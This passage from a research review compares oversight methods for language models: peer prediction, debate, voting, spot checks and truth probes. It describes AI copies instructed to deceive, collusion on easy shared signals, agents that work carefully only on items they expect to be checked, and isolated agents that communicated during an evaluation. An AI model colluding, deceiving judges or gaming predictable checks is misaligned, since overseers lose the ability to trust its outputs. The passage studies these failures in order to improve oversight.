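In debate, the copies' rewards sum to zero, so no change to their shared policy can raise the total unless they have an outside interest of the kind described earlier. But training can still make the policy better at misleading the judge from either side, which makes the judge's verdicts worse.

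### Tests with a deceptive majority

To see what happens when several agents deceive at once, Qiu and colleagues ran groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B with one, two or three copies instructed to deceive, and compared the average scores of honest and deceptive participants. The result depended on the predictor model:

| Deceptive copies | Higher scores with Mistral-7B as predictor | Higher scores with SmolLM-360M as predictor |
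|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest | Honest |
| 2 of 4 | Deceptive | Honest |
| 3 of 4 | Deceptive | Mixed results |

Mistral-7B, which is almost as large as the participants, rewarded whichever side had the majority and favoured deception when the sides were equal. SmolLM-360M, about one-twentieth of the participants' size, did better. The researchers write in their discussion that SmolLM-360M could still detect deception by a majority, but they are more cautious in the graph's caption, where they note that the measurements disagree when three of the four copies deceive.

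The researchers also measured how much a single participant would lose by switching from honesty to deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With SmolLM-360M as the predictor, a participant scored higher overall by being honest in all three groups. This is encouraging because the theorem guarantees it only when the others are honest. But it doesn't show that honest participants outscore deceptive ones, which is what matters to a developer who ranks the answers to build training pairs.

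These experiments test deceptive majorities more than collusion. No copy was told to agree with the others on one falsehood, and none learned from its scores. Copies that coordinated on a single lie would make one another's answers easier to predict, so they would probably be harder to catch. Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for guarantees like those of Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of computer systems that keep working when some of their parts send false information.

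### Does mixing model families help?

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to use models from different companies. Liu found a clear benefit in mathematics. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition. The most common of the 12 answers was correct on 36.7% of the problems. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different families was correct on 56.7%. These were all the problems for which at least one of the 12 solutions was correct.

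Some of this six-problem gain could come from the other models being better at mathematics. But Liu also compared panels matched for size and accuracy, and concluded that the gain came from less correlated errors. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, the improvement was only 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

Mixed panels still shared some errors. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 competition problems, but they did on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Liu attributes the last figure to the multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers coincide.

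Kohli's results are less favourable. Models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs contained models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven companies was worth 1.9 independent votes, less than the original nine-model panel. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap to independent voting.

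The two studies are compatible because Liu compared a mixed panel with repeated samples from one model, while Kohli compared a mixed panel with fully independent voters and with the panel's best member. A developer choosing between copies and a mixed panel has good reason to prefer the mixed panel, but shouldn't count each company as an independent vote. The benefit also depends on the task, since wrong answers can vary much more on a mathematics problem than on a three-option question.

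Choosing models from different companies also doesn't ensure that their errors differ. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. In principle, a developer could instead measure how correlated the models' errors are and choose models on that basis. Kohli calculates that lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the value of nine judges from 2.2 independent votes to 3.5. Measuring the correlation requires questions with known answers, because a developer can't tell from agreement alone whether two models share knowledge or mistakes.

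Using models from different families helps against collusion mainly because their parameters are separate. An update to one no longer changes the others, so the usual test of whether an agent gains by deviating alone applies again. Training can still lead them to the same easily computed signal, though.

### Does isolation help?

Keeping agents apart while they answer prevents copying and stops one agent from persuading the rest to accept its typical error. Debate can keep agents apart only for their opening answers, because they must then read each other's arguments.

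Isolation can fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation.

Perfectly isolated copies still have the same parameters and often the same prompt, so they can apply the same formula to the same text and reach the same answer without communicating. A developer could word the question differently for each copy, as Yang and colleagues did for one model in each pair that supervised each other. Rewording would disrupt a formula based on the exact text, but not one based on the question's subject, and it wouldn't remove a false belief that all the copies hold.

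## What a few checked answers add

Developers can usually check a few answers even when they can't check them all. A teacher can grade some of the essays, and a company can pay experts to spend a week on one of a model's proofs. How much a check helps depends on the method. One label can settle which side of a probe means true, whereas peer prediction can need more checks than a scheme that doesn't use peers' answers.

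### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

Gao and colleagues published the result about peer prediction in the same 2016 paper in which they proved that agents may prefer to report a shared signal that takes little effort to observe. In a *spot check*, a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, judges a randomly chosen item, and the agent's payment for that item depends on agreeing with the evaluator. For the unchecked items, Gao and colleagues compare paying by a peer prediction rule with paying a fixed amount whatever the agent reports.

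In the earlier example, Alice and Bob label solutions "right" or "wrong", and can judge either correctness or length. Suppose that judging correctness takes effort worth 0.05 points and that the evaluator is always right. An agent that judges correctness matches the evaluator 80% of the time, which is 0.30 above the 50% expected by chance. An agent that judges length does no better than chance.

| Payment per solution | Both judge correctness | Both judge length |
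|---|---:|---:|
| Checked | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unchecked, peer prediction | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Unchecked, fixed payment | same | same |
| Cost of effort | 0.05 | 0 |

Let p be the share of solutions that the evaluator checks. With fixed payments for the rest, judging correctness pays when

0.30p ≥ 0.05

so the evaluator has to check about 17% of solutions. Honesty is then each agent's best strategy whatever the others do. With peer prediction for the rest, both agents prefer the honest equilibrium only when

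0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.05 ≥ 0.46(1 − p)

which requires checking about 57%. The peer prediction rule pays 0.28 points more for judging length, and the checks have to cancel that bonus as well as cover the cost of effort.

The answer depends on the reward for agreeing on the low-effort signal. If judging length together scored exactly 0.18, the same as honesty, both schemes would need to check 17% of answers. If it scored less, peer prediction would reduce the number of checks. Gao and colleagues prove the general version. If the low-effort equilibrium exists and every agent prefers it when effort is no burden and nobody checks, combining peer prediction with spot checks never requires fewer checks than spot checks alone. They show this condition holds for every peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how signals are distributed.

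Their proof assumes that the low-effort signal takes no effort to get, is unrelated to quality and is identical for all agents, although they say that the results extend to less extreme cases. It also assumes that agents use one strategy for every item and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on their reports. The comparison sets a high standard for peer prediction, since every agent has to *prefer* the honest equilibrium. In the example, honesty is already an equilibrium with no checks, so the extra checks matter only if agents might move together to the other equilibrium, as copies of one model might well do.

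### Replies to the 2016 result

The paper's subtitle is *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aim to refute or at least qualify that claim. They object that the theorem fixes the size of the payments, although a designer could check less often and pay more for each check. In the example, making the payments for checked solutions ten times as large would lower the required checking rate to 1.7% for spot checks alone and 10% for the combined scheme, so the combined scheme would still need more checking.

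They also object that the theorem adds up payments item by item, whereas a tournament pays agents by rank and can often motivate effort with smaller payments. This objection is stronger. A tournament's total prize is fixed, so agents that all judge length share the same amount as honest agents would and gain only the effort they save.

Their main complaint is that the theorem assumes its conclusion. When effort is free, any positive share of spot checks is enough to make honesty the best strategy, so assuming that a peer prediction rule meets the theorem's condition already implies that the rule saves no checks. This is a fair account of the logic, but whether a rule meets the condition is a factual question. The answer depends on whether agents share a signal that earns them a higher reward than honesty, and Xu and colleagues accept that they often do. People who label chatbot responses,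 for example, can judge how authoritative a response sounds more easily than whether it is true.

Xu and colleagues propose measuring a rule by the share of tasks a spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate effort equally well. They simulated 50 workers who chose among four labels, with five workers on each task. At a moderate level of effort, output agreement motivated workers as well as checking more than 60% of the tasks, and the correlated agreement rule did as well as checking slightly less than 50%. At low effort, the peer prediction rules were equivalent to checking a much smaller share, because each worker's peers were also giving noisy answers.

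The simulated workers behind these impressive figures always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort each saw independent random noise. This removes the problem Gao and colleagues raised and explains how output agreement, which pays the maximum when everyone answers "yes", could do so well. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) reports less favourable results for the standard rules, whose payments were mostly weakly related to grading accuracy in its experiments. It too leaves for later work the signals that workers can get with little effort.

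Other researchers have tried to make better use of the checks. De Alfaro and colleagues arranged students in a tree, with teachers checking the top layer and peer prediction rewarding the layers below. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, provided that the top students have enough incentive and all students know their layer. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed rewarding better-informed agents for also predicting the less informed agents' signals, which take little effort to obtain. This assumes that the better-informed agents can see those signals too. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019), the chance of a check depends on what students report, which can reduce the teaching assistant's workload.

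### One label for a probe's sign, many for its meaning

A probe fitted by contrast-consistent search doesn't show which end of its direction means "true". If a researcher knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the end where the probe puts that statement is probably the true end, unless the probe has misclassified it. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, one label identifies the true end 90% of the time, and a majority of three independent labels does so 97% of the time. The first experiments with these probes found an average accuracy of 71%, at which a majority of eleven labels identifies the true end about 93% of the time. A few labels would also expose peer prediction agents that had all swapped "true" and "false".

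Labels are much less effective at showing that the direction represents truth. In the earlier example of 100 claims, popular belief was right about 80. A probe that tracked popular belief perfectly would agree with k randomly chosen labels with probability

0.8ᵏ

which is 33% for five labels and 11% for ten. The researcher would need 14 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one misconception. Even then, a single disagreement would prove little, because a probe that really tracked truth would also make some mistakes.

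If the probe tracks the beliefs of the person supplying the labels, no number of labels can help, because the probe would be wrong only where that person's labels were also wrong.

### Mixing easy labels with unlabelled questions

A checked label can have more influence in a coherence search, because the model uses it to predict other labels. In the earlier calculation for internal coherence maximization, labels that followed popular belief scored 104 points more than labels that followed the facts. Suppose a researcher fixes the correct label for one misconception. If the model gives that label a probability of 3% when the other labels follow popular belief, the popular labelling loses

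50 × (log 0.97 − log 0.03) ≈ 174 points

and the facts now score higher. One label is enough in this simplified case, but a randomly chosen label has only a one in five chance of falling on a misconception. The search would also have to find the better labelling.

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a related idea, using probes instead of a coherence search. They hoped to identify prominent features using unlabelled questions from the target task, and to rule out the irrelevant ones using easy labelled questions. The easy questions were about which of two numbers was larger. They trained one probe to minimise a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent loss on the target questions and the ordinary prediction error on the easy ones.

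A second method used the easy set to weight the directions in the ensembles described earlier. Each direction's weight was proportional to

exp( (A − 0.5) / 0.1 )

where A is the chance that the direction ranks a true statement above a false one. A direction with A = 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that only guesses. But if it is the only good direction among 128, it still has just 30% of the total weight.

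On political statements, the probe trained on both kinds of data still matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. The PCA ensembles avoided this problem, but the distraction in the online comments still affected them. None of the combined methods reliably gave lower confidence to political value judgements.

Another test measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one. The sequences available for training were all or nearly all safe. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on the easy number comparisons ranked them correctly 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. Adding unlabelled data to the easy labels apparently did more harm than good here, as adding peer prediction to spot checks can. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained the same way scored only 67%, so its success may depend on model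 size.

### Votes that count more when code confirms them

When rewards come from a majority vote, a computer can check the answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to read each sampled response and write a short program that recomputes the answer. A response whose answer matches the program's output typically gets five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes then sets the training reward as usual.

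Suppose 30 of 64 responses give the answer 12, with none confirmed, and 10 give the answer 15, with eight confirmed. The plain vote selects 12. The weighted vote, which counts each confirmed response five times, selects 15 by 8 × 5 + 2 = 42 votes to 30.

The table shows accuracy after training with plain majority rewards and then with tool-verified ones, on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

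| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% → 17.1% | 31.3% → 34.2% | 61.6% → 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.4% → 89.5% |

Verification helped in all 15 comparisons, including those with two other models. Most of the gains are small, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so five percentage points there equals 1.5 problems.

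False majorities were common, especially on the harder tests. A plain vote over 16 samples from the Qwen2.5-Math model was wrong on about 81% of AIME problems, 51% of AMC problems and 35% of MATH-500 problems. Verification changed the winning answer on only 5.4% of AIME problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems. It changed the fewest answers on AIME, where false majorities were most common, so most of them must have survived there. Extra votes can't help if no sample contains the right answer, or if the program fails to confirm it.

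The checks are also unreliable. The model that wrote the programs for Qwen2.5-Math judged about 73% of responses correctly, which may be why counting only confirmed responses worked less well than giving them extra weight. In a test with a very small model as the checker, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain majority rewards. The small checker often wrote a program that just printed the answer it was supposed to test, so its confirmation added no evidence.

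A more reliable tool made a much larger difference on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Liao and colleagues had the checker translate each solution into logical constraints for a program that tests whether they are consistent. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training with plain majority rewards and 78.5% with verification.

### A check in every debate

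In a recursive debate, the judge examines one small step at the end, such as whether 57 is prime, and the result decides the reward. This resembles a spot check on every question. The opponent chooses the step, so one check can test a whole argument if the opponent can find the flaw.

However, the check is only as reliable as the judge, and a training run of 100,000 debates needs 100,000 verdicts. Developers therefore tend to use a model as the judge, and can test it with their few trusted answers. If its verdicts are right in 60 of 100 randomly chosen debates, its accuracy on debates like these is probably between 50% and 70%, which is barely enough evidence that the reward favours the truth.

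### Checks that agents can see coming

In the spot-check example, checking 17% of the solutions is enough only if that rate holds for every kind of solution an agent can recognise. Suppose half the solutions are short, and the evaluator can check only short ones. Checking a third of them gives an overall rate of 17%, but long solutions are never checked. An agent that notices this can judge the short solutions carefully and put no effort into the long ones. The 2016 theorem excludes this behaviour by assuming that the evaluator picks items to check at random and that agents use the same strategy for every item.

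A fixed model gains no reward by treating the checked questions differently, but those questions must still resemble the unchecked ones for the results to carry over. A probe's success at comparing numbers did not show whether it would track facts or political leaning on political statements. A program that catches arithmetic mistakes provides no evidence about historical claims.

A developer can meet both conditions by choosing questions at random from the whole set, keeping the choice hidden from the agents, and answering the chosen questions however much time or money that takes. This is impossible if the set includes questions that nobody can check. The developer then has to rely on the questions that people can check, and a capable model may be able to tell which ones those are.

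## Measurements of several methods on the same questions

Accuracy figures for different methods are hard to compare when the methods were tested on different models and questions. A few experiments have tested two or more methods on the same data, but some important pairs remain untested.

### Peer prediction against a model judge

Qiu and colleagues used three methods to score the same answers, which came from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether the answers were right, and repeated this with scoring models of six sizes. The scoring model was the predictor in peer prediction, and in the judge method it rated each answer from 1 to 10.

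| Size of scoring model | Peer prediction | Consistency score | Model judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.023 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | 0.080 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.151 | 0.238 |

The paper doesn't define its consistency score, so that column is weak evidence about contrast-consistent search or internal coherence maximization. In the other two columns, peer prediction is best with a 0.5B model and worst with a 7B one, while the judge is useless at 0.5B and best at 7B.

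The judge improves because a larger model can work out more of the answers itself. Peer prediction's decline is harder to explain. The researchers compare the predictor to a juror, who learns less from a witness when the case is already clear. This explains why scores might become less informative as the predictor model grows, but not why wrong answers would score higher than right ones.

A small calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose Alice and Bob answer two-option questions and are each right 80% of the time. Their mistakes overlap, so Bob is right 90% of the time when Alice is right, but only 40% of the time when she is wrong. A strong predictor model knows the correct answers and all these percentages. A weak one can't tell which answer is correct and knows only that Alice and Bob agree 84% of the time. Alice's average scores, in bits, are then:

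| | Alice is right | Alice is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong predictor model | +0.05 | +0.55 |
| Weak predictor model | +0.51 | −0.21 |

The strong model already assigns a high probability to Bob being right, so a right answer from Alice adds little information, while a wrong one is useful evidence that Bob may be wrong too. Scores from the weak model mostly reward agreement, and right answers agree more often.

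The strong model could still rank answers to a *single* question well. If Bob is right, Alice scores +0.17 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. The negative correlation in this example comes from comparing answers to different questions, since Alice tends to be wrong on questions that Bob also gets wrong. Qiu and colleagues also appear to have computed their correlations across questions. Qwen2.5-7B may have done well as a predictor model in the earlier deception test because that test compared an honest and a deceptive copy question by question. Training pairs also come from the same question, so the table may be a poor guide to their quality.

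### Low correlations and the case for weak predictor models

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the fact that a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a right-or-wrong label. This effect is too small to explain the table. If half the answers are right and the scores follow a bell curve, scores that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with the labels. The maximum could be much lower if the scores were very skewed, but the likelier explanation is that the scores mostly reflect other things, such as the wording of long answers and the difficulty of each question.

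The correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. If right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, this chance is about 61% for peer prediction with the 0.5B model, 64% for the 7B judge and 41% for peer prediction with the 7B model.

A 0.5B model was more useful as a predictor than as a judge, and as a predictor it came close to the 7B judge, which matters if a developer trusts only very small models. A developer who trusts a 7B model would have done better to ask it directly, at least for judging correctness. Finding the best predictor size also requires some known answers, and choosing the 1B model instead would have lost three-quarters of the correlation. These results therefore support a narrower claim than "weak predictor models suffice".

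The judge was also a fairly weak baseline, because its prompt told it to output only a number, which left no room to reason first. In the deception tests, the researchers also gave judges up to six graded examples and found much the same pattern, but they don't report a test in which the judge reasoned before answering.

Peer prediction takes somewhat more computing than a judge does. Scoring about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours with two 8B participants and a 7B predictor model, compared with 10 to 30 with one 8B participant and a 7B judge. The GPU time per participant is therefore similar. The gap widens with larger groups because peer prediction scores every pair. Ten participants require 100 scoring rounds per question for each predictor model, while a judge reads only ten answers. A 0.5B predictor model would presumably take considerably less computing.

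### Coherence across related solutions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues compared coherence with another kind of judge. They had GPT-5 solve applied mathematics problems from the HARDMath benchmark, sometimes honestly and sometimes under instructions to be incorrect but convincing. They grouped the solutions into collections of about five on related topics and scored each collection in two ways with Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too small to check the mathematics.

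The first score was the sum of the log-probabilities that the small model gave to the solutions separately. The second measured how much more probable the solutions became when the model read them together:

score = log p(all the solutions) − Σ log p(each solution alone)

For two solutions, this equals log p(second given first) − log p(second). Peer prediction uses the same formula for Alice and Bob, but here the two solutions are for different questions.

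The deceptive solutions scored higher than the honest ones on the first measure and lower on the second. The researchers suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it. Each deceptive solution may look plausible alone, but it fits less well with solutions to related problems.

The result is interesting, but the first score only measures how predictable a text is, and nobody asked the "judge" model whether the solution was correct. The paper presents the result as a graph without an error rate, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the correlations above. GPT-5 was also following an instruction to deceive. The paper's further claim that making answers plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful doesn't follow, since a set of false answers can also support one another.

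They also tested which kind of model should do the scoring. They scored the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to research questions, then measured how well the scores matched the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. The trend in this match as the scoring model grew was most favourable for base models, less so for models trained to reason, and least favourable for ordinary chat models. However, eight chatbots is a small sample, and the ratings measure what people prefer rather than whether the answers are true.

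### Discussion against a plain vote

The best-studied comparison is between majority voting and the kind of debate in which models discuss their answers before voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave five copies of a model questions from seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the initial answers with several forms of discussion. The table gives average accuracy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
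|---|---:|---:|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central copy combines answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the highest average for both models, although two rounds of discussion in which everyone reads everyone else's answers take three times as many responses as voting. With Qwen, the lead comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Without that benchmark, the two methods are level at about 73%. With Llama, voting still leads by 69.7% to 67.2%.

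Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of discussion. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After reading the other agents' answers, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the new weights are 6 and 4, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. In any one discussion the chance may rise to 80% or fall to 30%, but the average stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

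Discussion can then make the final vote slightly worse. In this example, a vote on the initial answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round of discussion is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the same answers have influenced all five, so their errors are correlated.

In the model, agents only count answers and ignore the arguments for them, which removes the main reason to expect discussion to help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that average accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and more confident answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and others that gives conditions under which discussion beats a vote. The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different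 assumptions, and experiments are needed to determine which assumptions are closer to how language models behave.

Later experiments mostly support Choi and colleagues' findings. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, comparing discussion among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples, so that each method used nine answers. Discussion did better than a single answer but not better than the vote. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion was slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

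Discussion corrects some errors. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, corrections outnumbered new mistakes, and teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. *When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that discussion improves accuracy more when the initial proposals more often include a correct answer. But with the same amount of computing, voting on extra samples works at least as well as discussion.

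None of this settles how well debate works when agents with opposing rewards argue before a judge.

### Measuring how far a protocol favours the truth

Researchers usually evaluate judged debate by the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a judge can be accurate without rewarding truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge that believed whatever the model said would be very accurate. But it would reward the model just as much for a lie as for the truth.

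They propose the *agent score difference*, which compares what an agent earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the judge always gives the answer the agent argues for, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

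Their experiments replace the logarithms with a squared-error score, for which the formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). The maximum is therefore 2. They used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three stronger models as agents, two of them tested with and without a calculator:

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap in the judge's probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
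| Judge decides alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Judge questions one adviser | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |

Debate gave agents the strongest reason to tell the truth, but it raised the judge's confidence in the right answer only modestly, from about 81% when the judge decided alone to 85%. The test used one judge and 100 questions, so the difference could change in a larger test. The gap between debate and questioning a single adviser was much bigger. Letting the judge ask questions made the judge easier to mislead, which is another reason to be wary of experiments that compare debate only with an adviser.

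The difference in favour of the truth was larger when debaters were more persuasive. Extra turns had no significant effect, possibly because the problems were too easy. The agents were also instructed to argue for one side, so the benchmark measures the reward for deception but doesn't show whether training would produce it.

### The missing trial of peer prediction against debate

None of these experiments compares peer prediction with debate before a judge, and none includes a probe. Qiu and colleagues used a judge without debaters, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues included debaters but no peers. Canavan and colleagues ran probes and bootstrapping on the same stress tests, but didn't test peer prediction or judged debate.

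A direct trial is feasible because the two lines of research already use similar measures. Qiu and colleagues measure how much a participant's score falls when it switches from honesty to deception, which is close to the agent score difference. Their score is in log-probabilities of text, while the agent score difference comes from a judge's confidence, so the trial would compare the share of questions on which honest answers score higher than deceptive ones.

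The same model would supply the peers and the debaters, and one smaller model would be both predictor and judge. With only two participants, peer prediction often distinguishes an honest one from a deceptive one, but an ideal predictor would give both the same score, so the trial should use more than two. Each method would get the same amount of computing, and the baselines would be a plain vote and a judge working alone. The researchers would withhold the correct answers from every method.

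The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of models. One set should have varied wrong answers, as in mathematics, and another should contain common misconceptions. In a third, the longer answer should usually be wrong, to test whether either reward favours length. The researchers should repeat each set with one, two and three deceptive participants out of four, using both copies of one model and a mix of models. If the two methods' results are independent, each set would need about 1,100 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80%.

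Those tests would measure only how the methods score fixed behaviour. In a second stage, the researchers would train identical copies of one model, one with each reward and one on the correct answers. They would fix the number of training steps in advance instead of stopping at the point of highest accuracy. They would track accuracy on new questions alongside the reward to see whether either method began to reward something other than the truth.
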